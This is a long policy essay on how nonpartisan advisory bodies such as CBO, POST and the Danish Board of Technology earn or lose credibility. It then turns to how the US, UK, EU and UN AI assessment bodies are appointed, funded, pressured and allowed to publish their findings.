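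A chancellor can also avoid a forecast by not asking for one. In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng announced the largest British tax cuts in fifty years without an OBR forecast, although the OBR had offered to provide one. Investors, worried about the missing forecast among other things, sold the pound and government bonds, and the government abandoned most of the plan within weeks. In 2024 Parliament passed a law requiring the Treasury to request an OBR assessment before it announces very large tax or spending measures.

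The parties share control of TAB's questions. Party groups and committees propose subjects, and one member from each group helps to choose among them. This arrangement resembles OTA's bipartisan board, but every party takes part, including the smallest. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs the office under contract, so the analysts are not parliamentary employees. Because the parties choose subjects by consensus, a party that fears the answer to a question can try to keep it off the list. The parliamentary committee accepts each final report before publication, which gives politicians a second chance to delay it.

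POST avoids this problem by letting its head and authors choose the subjects. They consider parliamentary business and members' questions when choosing, and outside experts review each briefing. The board only advises. It includes MPs in rough proportion to party strength, as well as peers and outside scientists. A staff that chooses its own subjects is harder to block, but it can spend time on questions that no politician needs answered.

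### Offices that lost their funding

POST has existed since 1989, but Parliament did not pay for it at first. Its supporters had asked Margaret Thatcher's government for money, and the government told them to show that members needed such an office, so they raised funds for a charity instead. Parliament took over the funding in 1992 and made POST permanent in 2000, partly because donations, even from respected scientific bodies, had made it look slightly less independent.

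Other offices have gone the opposite way. The Danish Board of Technology became famous for panels in which ordinary citizens questioned experts and wrote a joint report. In 2011 the government decided to end its funding, and the board continued as a private foundation. The Flemish Parliament in Belgium closed its technology institute in 2012. Legislatures could pass laws without either office's work, which was also OTA's weakness.

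Producing budget analysis does not guarantee an advisory body's survival either. Hungary created a Fiscal Council with its own expert staff in 2008. The council criticised the budget plans of Viktor Orbán's new government in 2010, and within months parliament removed its funding and staff. Its replacement kept the name but had three members and no comparable office of economists. The original council was less than two years old, and few politicians depended on its figures, whereas many depend on CBO's.

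### When neutral rules carry values

An office can treat every party's bills alike and still use assumptions that favour one kind of policy. The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, makes this case against CBO, and its clearest example is public investment.

CBO's 2016 report on the subject, as the magazine describes it, estimates that investment by all levels of government earns about 8 per cent a year, or three-quarters of the private return. It assumes that an extra federal dollar raises total public investment by only two-thirds of a dollar, because states and cities cut their own spending. A federal dollar therefore earns about half as much as a private one (two-thirds of three-quarters), or roughly 5 per cent.

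The economist Mark Paul calls these assumptions "very wrong". He cites Pedro Bom and Jenny Ligthart's survey of 68 studies, which found an average return on public investment of 10 per cent in the short run and 16 per cent in the long run. The magazine compares these figures with CBO's 5 per cent, but CBO's 8 per cent is the fairer comparison because the 5 per cent figure also allows for the cuts by states and cities.

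The choice of study can nearly double the estimated benefit of federal investment. CBO's assumptions imply that $50 billion of investment adds about $2.7 billion a year to output. Using Bom and Ligthart's short-run figure, with the rest of the calculation unchanged, would raise this to $3.3 billion, and their long-run figure would raise it to $5.3 billion.

CBO did discuss the survey in its report, but gave it less weight because studies of more recent periods had found smaller effects. It concluded that its own figure was consistent with the "range of estimates found in the research literature". This is a good answer to a charge of bad faith but a weaker defence of the figure, because a higher one could also have fallen within the range.

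The magazine also objects to what CBO leaves out. A cost estimate covers only the federal budget, usually over ten years, so it excludes most of what a climate law might achieve by 2060. In 2021 CBO noted that climate change could reduce spending on Medicare and pensions to the extent that participants die younger. The arithmetic may be correct, but it doesn't help decide whether the government should prevent those deaths.

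CBO can reply that Congress asked it to estimate costs, and that members must weigh the benefits themselves. It also sometimes describes effects beyond the ten-year period or outside the official rules. The American Prospect concedes that Congress may be the root of the problem, because it directs CBO and decides how to use its numbers. But this arrangement is not neutral if members receive a precise figure for costs and hear about benefits only in speeches.

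Conservatives also make a version of this objection. For years Republicans wanted CBO to use dynamic scoring, which counts how a tax cut changes the size of the economy and so makes tax cuts look cheaper. Robert Reischauer, a former director, called it "ideology, not economics". Dan Crippen, whom Republicans had appointed, refused to adopt it, and the Republican chair of the House Budget Committee told a meeting in 2002 that "CBO sucks". Crippen's successor, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, also a Republican choice, thought that leaving out economic growth was an assumption too. He told his reluctant staff that they would do dynamic scoring even if he had to write in every number himself. The Daily Signal's *How a 'Nonpartisan' Government Budget Office May Be Misleading Lawmakers on Spending* reported conservative complaints about CBO's projections during the debate on the 2025 tax law.

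A remark by Rudy Penner, who ran CBO in the 1980s, is better evidence of hidden values than any of these technical disputes. He recalled that he could not take positions on policy but felt it was "safe for me to be against deficits". Leaders of both parties disliked deficits at the time, so nobody objected, and journalists gave the office credit for opposing them.

Competent economists disagree about all these assumptions, but that does not mean CBO chose them to help a party. CBO published its assumption about public investment five years before the Biden bills that it hurt, which is evidence against a partisan motive. The same party chose both Crippen and Holtz-Eakin, yet they disagreed about dynamic scoring, and Crippen disappointed the people who had backed him.

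Even so, a low assumed return hurts supporters of public investment more than their opponents. CBO could reduce the harm by also publishing the result under the main rival assumption, so that members of Congress could see whether they disagreed about economics or about goals.

### Which science each party cites

Publishing a finding makes it possible for opponents to believe it, but doesn't ensure that they will. Comparing what the parties cite is one way to study whether they share any evidence. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025) traced the references to scientific papers in 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 from ideological think tanks.

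Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, its citations to science rose by an average of 196 over the following two years, so the subjects a committee handles do not fully explain the difference. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as right-leaning ones.

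The parties also cited different papers. Of the papers that committees cited at least twice, 31 per cent were cited by both Democrats and Republicans. If party had made no difference to citations, the figure would have been about 59 per cent. Furnas and colleagues compare two think-tank documents on the minimum wage. The left-leaning document mostly cited research on how a higher minimum wage affects income distribution, while the right-leaning one mostly cited research on jobs. Only one of the 62 papers they cited appeared in both documents, though each document could still have described its own papers accurately.

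Furnas and colleagues also surveyed roughly 3,500 people who work in or around government, including congressional staff, civil servants, lobbyists and judges. Among Democrats, 96 per cent at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64 per cent of Republicans. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, were rated very trustworthy on public policy by 61 per cent of Democrats and 23 per cent of Republicans. The Academies serve no party, so neutral status alone was not enough to earn equal trust from both.

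A citation is poor evidence that a committee believes a source, because the committee may cite it to justify a decision it has already made. Most American scientists are Democrats, so they may study questions that interest Democrats and leave Republicans with less to cite. Republicans may also be sceptical because Data for Progress, a progressive organisation, helped to fund the research. The data are public, so critics can check the counts.

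In a follow-up, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) looked at the papers that both sides cite. These made up 6.7 per cent of the total, compared with the 14.1 per cent expected if party made no difference. They tended to be older and more prominent among scientists, and were common in public finance, health costs and drug pricing but scarce in environmental governance and in research on race and gender. Shared citation was about half the level expected by chance in economics, and only 20 to 25 per cent of that level in computer science.

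Shared citations are most common in subjects close to CBO's own. Decades of neutral budget analysis may have given the parties common evidence on these subjects. It is just as possible that money is easier to agree about than race or climate, and that CBO has kept its reputation because it works on the easier subjects. Furnas and Wang's results are correlations and fit either explanation.

Partisan organisations also produce much of the available policy analysis. Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, found that when government bodies cite a policy document that draws on science, it comes from a think tank more often than from another government body. House and Senate committees cite more left-leaning think tanks under Democratic control and more right-leaning ones under Republican control. Left-leaning think tanks, which cite more science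 than right-leaning ones, cited each other about ten times as often as they cited the right, while right-leaning think tanks cited their own side a little more than twice as often as the left. In both camps, documents that cite science are less isolated from the other side, but this may be because organisations that already want to reach opponents are more likely to cite science.

### What legislators do with a briefing

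Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, tested how information affects legislators in an experiment he describes in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022). He worked as an unpaid intern for a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs in an unnamed southern state. In 2015 he prepared briefings on 16 real bills and briefed about 75 legislators on four bills each, with a one-page summary and about 15 minutes of discussion. He chose each legislator's four bills at random, so he could attribute differences in support to the briefings.

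About one in twenty of the legislators briefed became a cosponsor because of the briefing. Zelizer repeated the experiment in 2016 and looked for effects on legislators who shared offices with those he had briefed. He had not briefed these colleagues, but the effect on them was about 60 per cent as large, or roughly one new cosponsor for every 33 briefings. He thinks the information spread through the legislators' assistants, who worked in the same room.

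The experiment shows that some legislators act on brief, factual advice. It does not show that they valued neutrality, because Zelizer never varied who gave the advice, and he was working for a group that supported veterans. The bills were also uncontroversial. One would have let students in military training keep a scholarship for longer, but failed because of its cost. Zelizer expects legislators to influence each other much less on contested issues, where they already have information and party positions.

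On the same podcast, Christian Fong describes a study of members of Congress who joined a committee in the middle of a session. Colleagues who had often cosponsored a new committee member's bills then voted with that member about four more times per session on the committee's subjects. They already agreed 73 per cent of the time, which left little disagreement to remove. Legislators seem to learn from knowledgeable colleagues who share their aims, as Crawford and Sobel's model predicts and Terry Moe's defenders would expect. A neutral office cannot rely on shared aims, so it has to earn legislators' trust in some other way.

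Neutral offices may also be slow to study new problems. Dye, in *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*, studied witnesses at congressional hearings from 1969 to 2021. Academics made up a larger share of witnesses when an issue was new, and Congress's own analytical agencies made up a larger share once the issue was established. Dye argues that an office that depends on politicians has little reason to study a subject before they ask about it. Legislators may therefore have no trusted neutral adviser when a problem first appears.

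Being better informed does not necessarily reduce partisan disagreement about facts. *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* (Lee, Nyhan and colleagues, 2021) compared the factual beliefs of government officials and the public. The officials were consistently better informed, but Democratic and Republican officials disagreed as much as ordinary Democrats and Republicans did.

### What economists think of CBO

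Economists agree much more widely than politicians do that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is credible. In 2017 CBO estimated that the House Republicans' health bill, the American Health Care Act, would leave 24 million more people uninsured. Some Republicans attacked the estimate, according to Chicago Booth's *What Economists Think about the Congressional Budget Office*. A panel of prominent academic economists then considered whether CBO had historically issued credible forecasts for both parties' proposals, given the legal limits on its assumptions. The Kent Clark Center's *The CBO* reports that 35 of the 39 who responded agreed or strongly agreed, two were uncertain, two had no opinion and none disagreed. All 39 also agreed that competent, non-partisan projections could differ substantially from what happens.

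These economists can judge CBO's methods better than a senator can, and some have advised presidents of one party or the other. However, several of those who agreed had little confidence in their answer, and one who strongly agreed had been an unpaid adviser to CBO. The economists also have the same training as CBO's staff, so if the profession undervalues public investment, as Mark Paul believes, a panel of professors is unlikely to notice. The survey is good evidence that experts see no partisan bias at CBO, but it offers little evidence on whether CBO's rules reflect value judgments.

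### Experiments on the public

Researchers can isolate the effect of neutrality by attributing the same finding to different sources. In one online experiment, people chose between two policies in several areas. Some also learned that research had found one policy more cost-effective, and the experimenters randomly attributed that research to a liberal, a conservative or a nonpartisan organisation. Without the research, 43 per cent chose the more cost-effective policy. Research from any of the three sources raised that share, and research from the nonpartisan source raised it most.

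In a Danish experiment reported in 2015, James Alt, David Lassen and John Marshall showed voters an unemployment forecast from the central bank, the government or the main opposition party. Politically knowledgeable voters took the source's credibility into account when they revised their expectations. Less knowledgeable voters also revised theirs, but distinguished little between the sources. An adviser's independence may therefore matter most to people who follow politics closely enough to know about it.

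More recent experiments concern news and social media, so they apply to government advisers only by analogy. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) varied only whether a fact-checker leaned liberal or conservative, and found that partisan fact-checkers could correct false beliefs. Neutrality may therefore help a source persuade people, but it may not be essential.

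In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), people judged news headlines with a credibility rating from either GroundNews, a company that compares news coverage, or ChatGPT. The GroundNews rating had the larger effect overall, but people discounted it when the headline did not suit their politics. Their politics affected their response to ChatGPT's rating less, perhaps because they thought ChatGPT was neutral. ChatGPT may easily lose this advantage, since *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that AI language models are less persuasive when seen as politically biased.

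None of these experiments tested legislators, who have more at stake than survey volunteers. If a senator accepts an unwelcome forecast, a bill the senator supports may fail.

### Persuasion, denial and procedure

Neutral advice could change politicians' minds, or it could make certain claims harder to defend in public without changing what politicians believe. In the spring of 2022, CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, told the Senate Budget Committee about a plan for the government to provide everyone with health insurance. He said it would greatly expand coverage and might reduce total national health spending, but would lower GDP by between 1 and 10 per cent over ten years. Bernie Sanders, the committee's chair and the plan's best-known supporter, asked him about the benefits of coverage. The committee's Republicans issued a press release about the damage to growth. Both sides cited CBO, but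 neither seems to have changed its mind.

That is evidence for the weaker effect. Each side could choose which finding to mention, but it would have had trouble claiming that CBO had found the opposite. Politicians can escape this limit by attacking CBO, as Gingrich did in 1998, but they then have more trouble using its next favourable estimate. Analysis probably does change some minds, mostly among uncommitted legislators. The public experiments, Zelizer's briefings and Senator Corker's attention to the 2017 health estimate all suggest this.

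CBO also has influence that does not depend on whether people believe its analysis. In the early 1990s Congress adopted rules requiring it to offset the cost of new benefits and tax cuts, and used CBO's estimates to apply those rules. Members began asking for informal estimates before they finished writing their bills, and shelved or rewrote the expensive ones. CBO's estimates are legally only advisory, and the budget committees enforce the rules. But a senator who thinks CBO's model is nonsense must still reduce a bill's official cost or find enough votes to set the rule aside. OTA had no similar role in legislative procedure, and POST has none now, so such offices can influence a decision only if someone believes their analysis.

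## How governments' AI assessment bodies are placed and controlled

The US government's AI testing centre has no role in lawmaking, and Congress has never passed a law setting out its duties. The Trump administration could therefore change its leaders, name and publications without anyone's permission. Britain's AI Security Institute also has no founding law. The European Union, by contrast, wrote its AI Office into a regulation that lets officials demand access to a company's model.

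### Three names in three years

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials said the change reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to the government technology site MeriTalk. In its announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the Commerce Department criticised "censorship and regulations" adopted in the name of national security and said the centre would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation.

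The centre's name changed, but Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to give it a legal basis, told a hearing in January 2026 that it had kept "many of the same functions" under both presidents.

In September 2026 Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence*, dates from 2017 but had adopted the term by 30 September. By 12 October news reports were using a third name for the centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

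NIST has since published the centre's guidance on preparing for incidents in "Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation". A reader who distrusts the president may take the new vocabulary as a sign that the staff do what he wants, even though it doesn't change any measurement.

### Testing models and promoting them

A standards institute is a sensible place for testers, because its staff specialise in measurement and companies are used to working with them. But the centre has other duties. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for it. Two were about promoting the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, one was about tracking competition with China, and two were about deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries.

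NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's current duties. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It compares American systems with foreign ones and looks for backdoors in adversaries' systems. It also represents the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

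Those duties can conflict. If the centre found that an American model gives useful help to someone making a pathogen, foreign regulators would cite the finding to argue for stricter rules. The centre's own representatives would then have to oppose those rules. CBO has no comparable problem, since nobody asks it to promote the bills whose costs it estimates.

The centre cannot compel anyone to cooperate. It made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and said it had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI plan. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the new agreements without saying why, according to Transformer's *Making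 CAISI the AI agency we need*. The article adds that no law obliges the companies or the rest of the government to act on the centre's findings.

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of the centre. The White House removed him four days later, according to Transformer. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* mentions reports that he was removed because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

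Burns would have supervised tests of his former employer's models, which is a reasonable cause for concern. But the centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led model alignment work at OpenAI and was still in his post in July. If working for a developer were disqualifying in itself, the administration should have doubted him too, although a director has more authority. The dispute with Anthropic therefore seems the likelier explanation, but the evidence for it comes from news reports, not a White House statement.

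Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, resigned after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the administration gave no reason. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked about both departures in a letter to the commerce secretary, writing that public reports indicated the White House had ousted both officials (Khanna, 2026). The reports of Fall's departure described a resignation, so a forced removal is well supported only for Burns.

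Arvind Raman, who directs NIST, then took charge of the centre as well. It still had no permanent head in November. No law gives the centre's director a fixed term or protection from removal, and a new appointee would know that one of the last two directors lasted four days and the other three months.

### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. It directed the treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the NSA, which collects foreign intelligence, decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. The order also called for a framework under which companies could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before sharing it with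 other trusted partners. The framework is voluntary, and the order says it does not authorise the government to license models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

A week later *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the story, says the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was one of those officials. The instruction came amid worries that criminals or hostile states might use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the pause, but said that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda.

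The security argument has some merit. If the centre reports that a model can break into a certain kind of network, attackers learn what to try before the network's owners have repaired it. But this does not justify withholding every finding, and nobody outside the government can check a classified test.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers and help American companies avoid unsafe Chinese models, though he supported the NSA's involvement. Khanna's letter in August also asked why officials had blocked the centre's reports. Interest from both parties suggests that the centre has some credibility in Congress. But the findings that Budd and Khanna praised or requested were mainly about Chinese models and did not hurt any American politician, so the letters reveal little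 about whether anyone would accept unwelcome findings.

The centre still published some of its work. On 17 July it released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The testers put models on a common scale of ability, on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half the tasks, a model scoring 400 points higher would solve about 91 per cent. GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, was roughly level with an OpenAI model from December 2025, and in cyber tasks with an Anthropic model from February. It was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison, and did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks.

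Later that month the American centre and the British institute published a joint preliminary assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, whose safeguards also failed to stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. These two assessments contradict some news reports that the centre has stopped publishing, though it may have stopped publishing assessments of American models. In late 2024 the centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, and its British partner published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The model assessments that the American centre is known to have published in 2026, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, were all of Chinese systems.

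The centre could have legitimate reasons for that choice. It can download a Chinese open-weight model without anyone's consent, and attackers can already examine the model. American developers share unreleased models under agreements that protect their secrets. But if the government reports the weaknesses of foreign models and not those of domestic ones, readers will get a misleading comparison even when every published figure is right.

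The reports on Chinese models may have become narrower too. In its 2025 AI plan, the administration told the centre to study whether these models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna cites reports that the centre has stopped publishing such results. The key findings on GLM-5.2 cover its capabilities and safeguards and do not mention censorship. The centre may have dropped its tests for censorship and party talking points, or run them and withheld the results. It may also simply have assigned its small staff to study cyberattacks, which had become the more urgent problem.

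Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that the White House did not plan to release its framework for voluntary testing. People familiar with the talks said they had included staff from the chipmaker Nvidia, whose chief executive is a prominent advocate of open models. It was unclear who would get early access to models as a "trusted partner". Without seeing the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply it equally to every company.

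### The decisions on Anthropic and OpenAI

As far as outsiders can tell, the centre had little influence on the government's most dramatic AI decisions of 2026. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* describes the government as blocking foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic disabled its new model, and Sy and Hudgins, in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, called the government's action unprecedented. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions after almost three weeks, saying the company had addressed the government's safety concerns.

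According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But none of the seven officials *Politico* named as taking part in the White House's first discussions of Mythos worked for the centre. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

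OpenAI's next model had a similar history. The White House asked the company to limit its release to users the government approved, and officials later allowed a wider release. Transformer describes the centre's part in that decision as peripheral too. In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating federal agencies' reports of security flaws. It named the Commerce Department as a participant, but NDTV noted that it did not name the centre.

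These accounts rely heavily on unnamed officials, who may have reasons to exaggerate their own influence or understate other people's. Officials can also ignore an adviser without politicising it. The president's aides were entitled to weigh the technical evidence against trade, national security and relations with a company they disliked. But because nobody published the test results, Congress had no published assessment to compare with Lutnick's partly technical claim that Anthropic had dealt with the safety concerns.

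### Moving closer to the White House

On 12 October The Information, a technology news site, cited a White House official as saying that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A senior Commerce Department official also told The Information that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the centre. If so, the White House was already helping to run the centre in about April, when Burns lost his job.

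The White House official explained the move by saying that problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI. The events of June support this argument, because test results from a unit within NIST had to pass through the Commerce Department to reach officials who were already arguing about what to do. An adviser in the White House could correct a technical mistake during the argument, which is much of the general case for close advisers. Kratsios had also told Congress in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", so he might prove a useful patron.

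In November the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026) cited two former officials, who would not give their names. They said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The headline went further than the story, which established that somebody had made the request but not how staff were carrying it out. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

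The Associated Press also reported that some people thought being closer to Trump would bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, while critics feared that officials might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, hoped that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts could make policy in the public interest. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had argued in June that the administration's openness to outside interests undermined trust in its oversight of AI.

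The hopes and the fears can both come true, because the same finding can gain influence with the president and lose credibility with his opponents. An informal arrangement adds another risk, because when staff answer to one boss on paper and another in practice, either boss can deny responsibility for a report that is never published. If a law or written order moved the officials, Congress could ask what instructions they received and from whom.

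The centre now has several bosses, but they do not protect it as opposed principals would in Bimber's theory. Raman, Lutnick, Kratsios and Cairncross all serve the same president, and none gains much from a finding that embarrasses him. They do have rivalries. *Inside the White House's AI power center* (Axios, 2026) reported that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI policy, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. The White House replied that the two men were working closely together. If Axios is right, the centre would be reporting to one side of an internal quarrel, and the other side might discount its results for that reason alone.

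Trump created another body on 4 October, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's work on AI. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the force, which reports to Trump and Wiles.

In late November the centre was still officially part of NIST. In early December administration officials met AI companies about the voluntary accord the companies had signed in September. According to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (iDNES.cz, 2026), the companies had promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and they want an independent committee overseeing their internal controls to meet by 31 January 2027. Under that plan, auditors whom the companies choose and pay would do much of the checking.

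### How much smaller is the American budget?

News reports have put Britain's spending on its institute at both eight times and almost six times that of the United States. Both figures are reasonable because they count different things.

Congress gave the American centre $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In November the Associated Press used that figure and put it at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies that the British budget was about $80 million. In July Transformer also counted half of a $10 million loan that the centre had received for two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, which brought the American total to $15 million. It put the British budget at "almost six times" that total, which implies just under $90 million.

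The remaining gap of up to $10 million probably comes from rounding and exchange rates. The British institute has advertised annual funding of £66 million, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. That is nearly nine times the money Congress provided and nearly six times the total including the loan. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff.

The loan made up a third of the centre's money for the year and came from a fund that the executive branch manages, so the executive branch, as well as Congress, could leave the centre short of money.

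### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when ministers said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Elected politicians are entitled to decide what a public body studies, but this decision leaves the institute with no official answer on some questions that divide the parties.

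The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which pays for it and answers to Parliament. Its officials are civil servants, whose code of conduct requires them to earn the trust of current ministers while remaining able to work for a future government of another party. This is close to Heclo's neutral competence. The institute says it is not a regulator, and companies give it access to their models voluntarily, as they do in the United States.

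The British institute is also close to the country's political leaders. According to Transformer, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, became its interim director in September 2025. Leung's two jobs put her closer to the head of government than anyone at the American centre was before October 2026. Developers still rely on the institute's work, which suggests that closeness alone does not ruin an assessor's credibility. OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none from the American centre.

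Publication by a company is useful because a minister cannot easily stop it, but the company chooses what to print. The institute also publishes its own research. It withholds details that would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets, and outsiders have to trust its judgment about which details those are.

The same department also wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and in 2025 it signed general cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A harsh assessment of either company's model would come from colleagues of the officials who negotiate with that company. This is the conflict between testing and promotion again. Britain's civil service rules offer only partial protection, because ministers of every party may want the investment.

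### The EU's AI Office and its scientific panel

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office in 2024 within its directorate for digital policy. The Commission appoints the office's head and funds the office from the EU budget. The office both advises and helps enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

The AI Act gives the Commission the power to request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and to appoint independent experts to test the model on its behalf. The American and British testers lack this power. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the act's timetable, the power to impose these fines began on 2 August 2026.

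The Commission may use this access only when a company's documents are not enough to show whether the company is complying, or when it needs to investigate risks on a European scale. The act therefore does not provide for routine tests before each release, though the voluntary agreements in Britain and America often do. An evaluator working under one of these agreements may see a new model before a regulator that can fine the company.

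The act also provides for a scientific panel, which is meant to include up to 60 experts. The Commission selects them for renewable two-year terms. They must be independent of AI developers, publish their financial and other interests, and take no instructions from anyone in their panel work. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a formal alert. The Commission may then demand documents or test the model, but it does not have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a company, but the Commission can decline.

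The panel's members can therefore reach their own conclusions but cannot follow them up alone. The Commission answers to the European Parliament, and its members come from different countries and parties, so its principals are somewhat more varied than those of a single president's administration. The commissioners may still share an interest in avoiding a trade dispute with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The AI Act also restricts what the Commission may reveal about companies' secrets, so the public may never see the evidence behind a decision not to act on a model.

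### International panels

The UN and a group of governments led by Britain have each commissioned scientists to review existing research on AI, but these scientists do not test models.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN secretary-general proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any country. The General Assembly approved the first list by a wide margin in February 2026, though the United States voted against it. The secretariat supports the panel from the UN's existing resources. The panel's main task is to write an annual summary report that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it.

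The International AI Safety Report began at the summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair and pays for the secretariat, which is based at the AI Security Institute. About 30 countries, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, nominated experts to comment on drafts. Bengio and the writers decide what goes into the report. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026.

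Having so many governments involved makes it hard for any one of them to dictate a conclusion. But a panel that has to stay acceptable to dozens of governments may avoid saying anything definite, like the office that kept quiet about which energy technology was better. Both groups also depend on what others have published. If the American centre keeps its tests of American models secret, the international reports will be weaker, however independent their writers are.

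| Body | Who appoints | Who funds | Access to models | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | The administration | Congress, plus a federal loan | Voluntary agreements | Commerce Department and White House |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Science department, under civil service rules | Science department | Voluntary agreements | The institute and its department; developers publish some results |
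| AI Office (EU) | European Commission | EU budget | Legal power to request it | The Commission, within secrecy rules |
| Scientific panel (EU) | European Commission | EU budget | Only through the Commission | The panel sends its alerts to the AI Office |
| Scientific panel (UN) | General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | UN's existing resources | None | The panel |
| International AI Safety Report | Britain chose the chair; governments and international bodies nominated advisers | British government | None | The chair and writers decide the content; Britain hosts the secretariat |

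### Altered findings and exposure to pressure

No public evidence shows that a politician changed a finding at any of these bodies. The critics the Associated Press quoted were describing what might happen. Khanna complained about a report that omitted censorship results, but nobody has shown that the centre misstated what it did measure.

Politicians have already acted on the American centre's staffing and publications. The White House removed Burns, though the reason is less well established than the removal itself. According to unnamed sources, officials also paused the centre's public reports, and the centre is not known to have published an assessment of a leading American model since.

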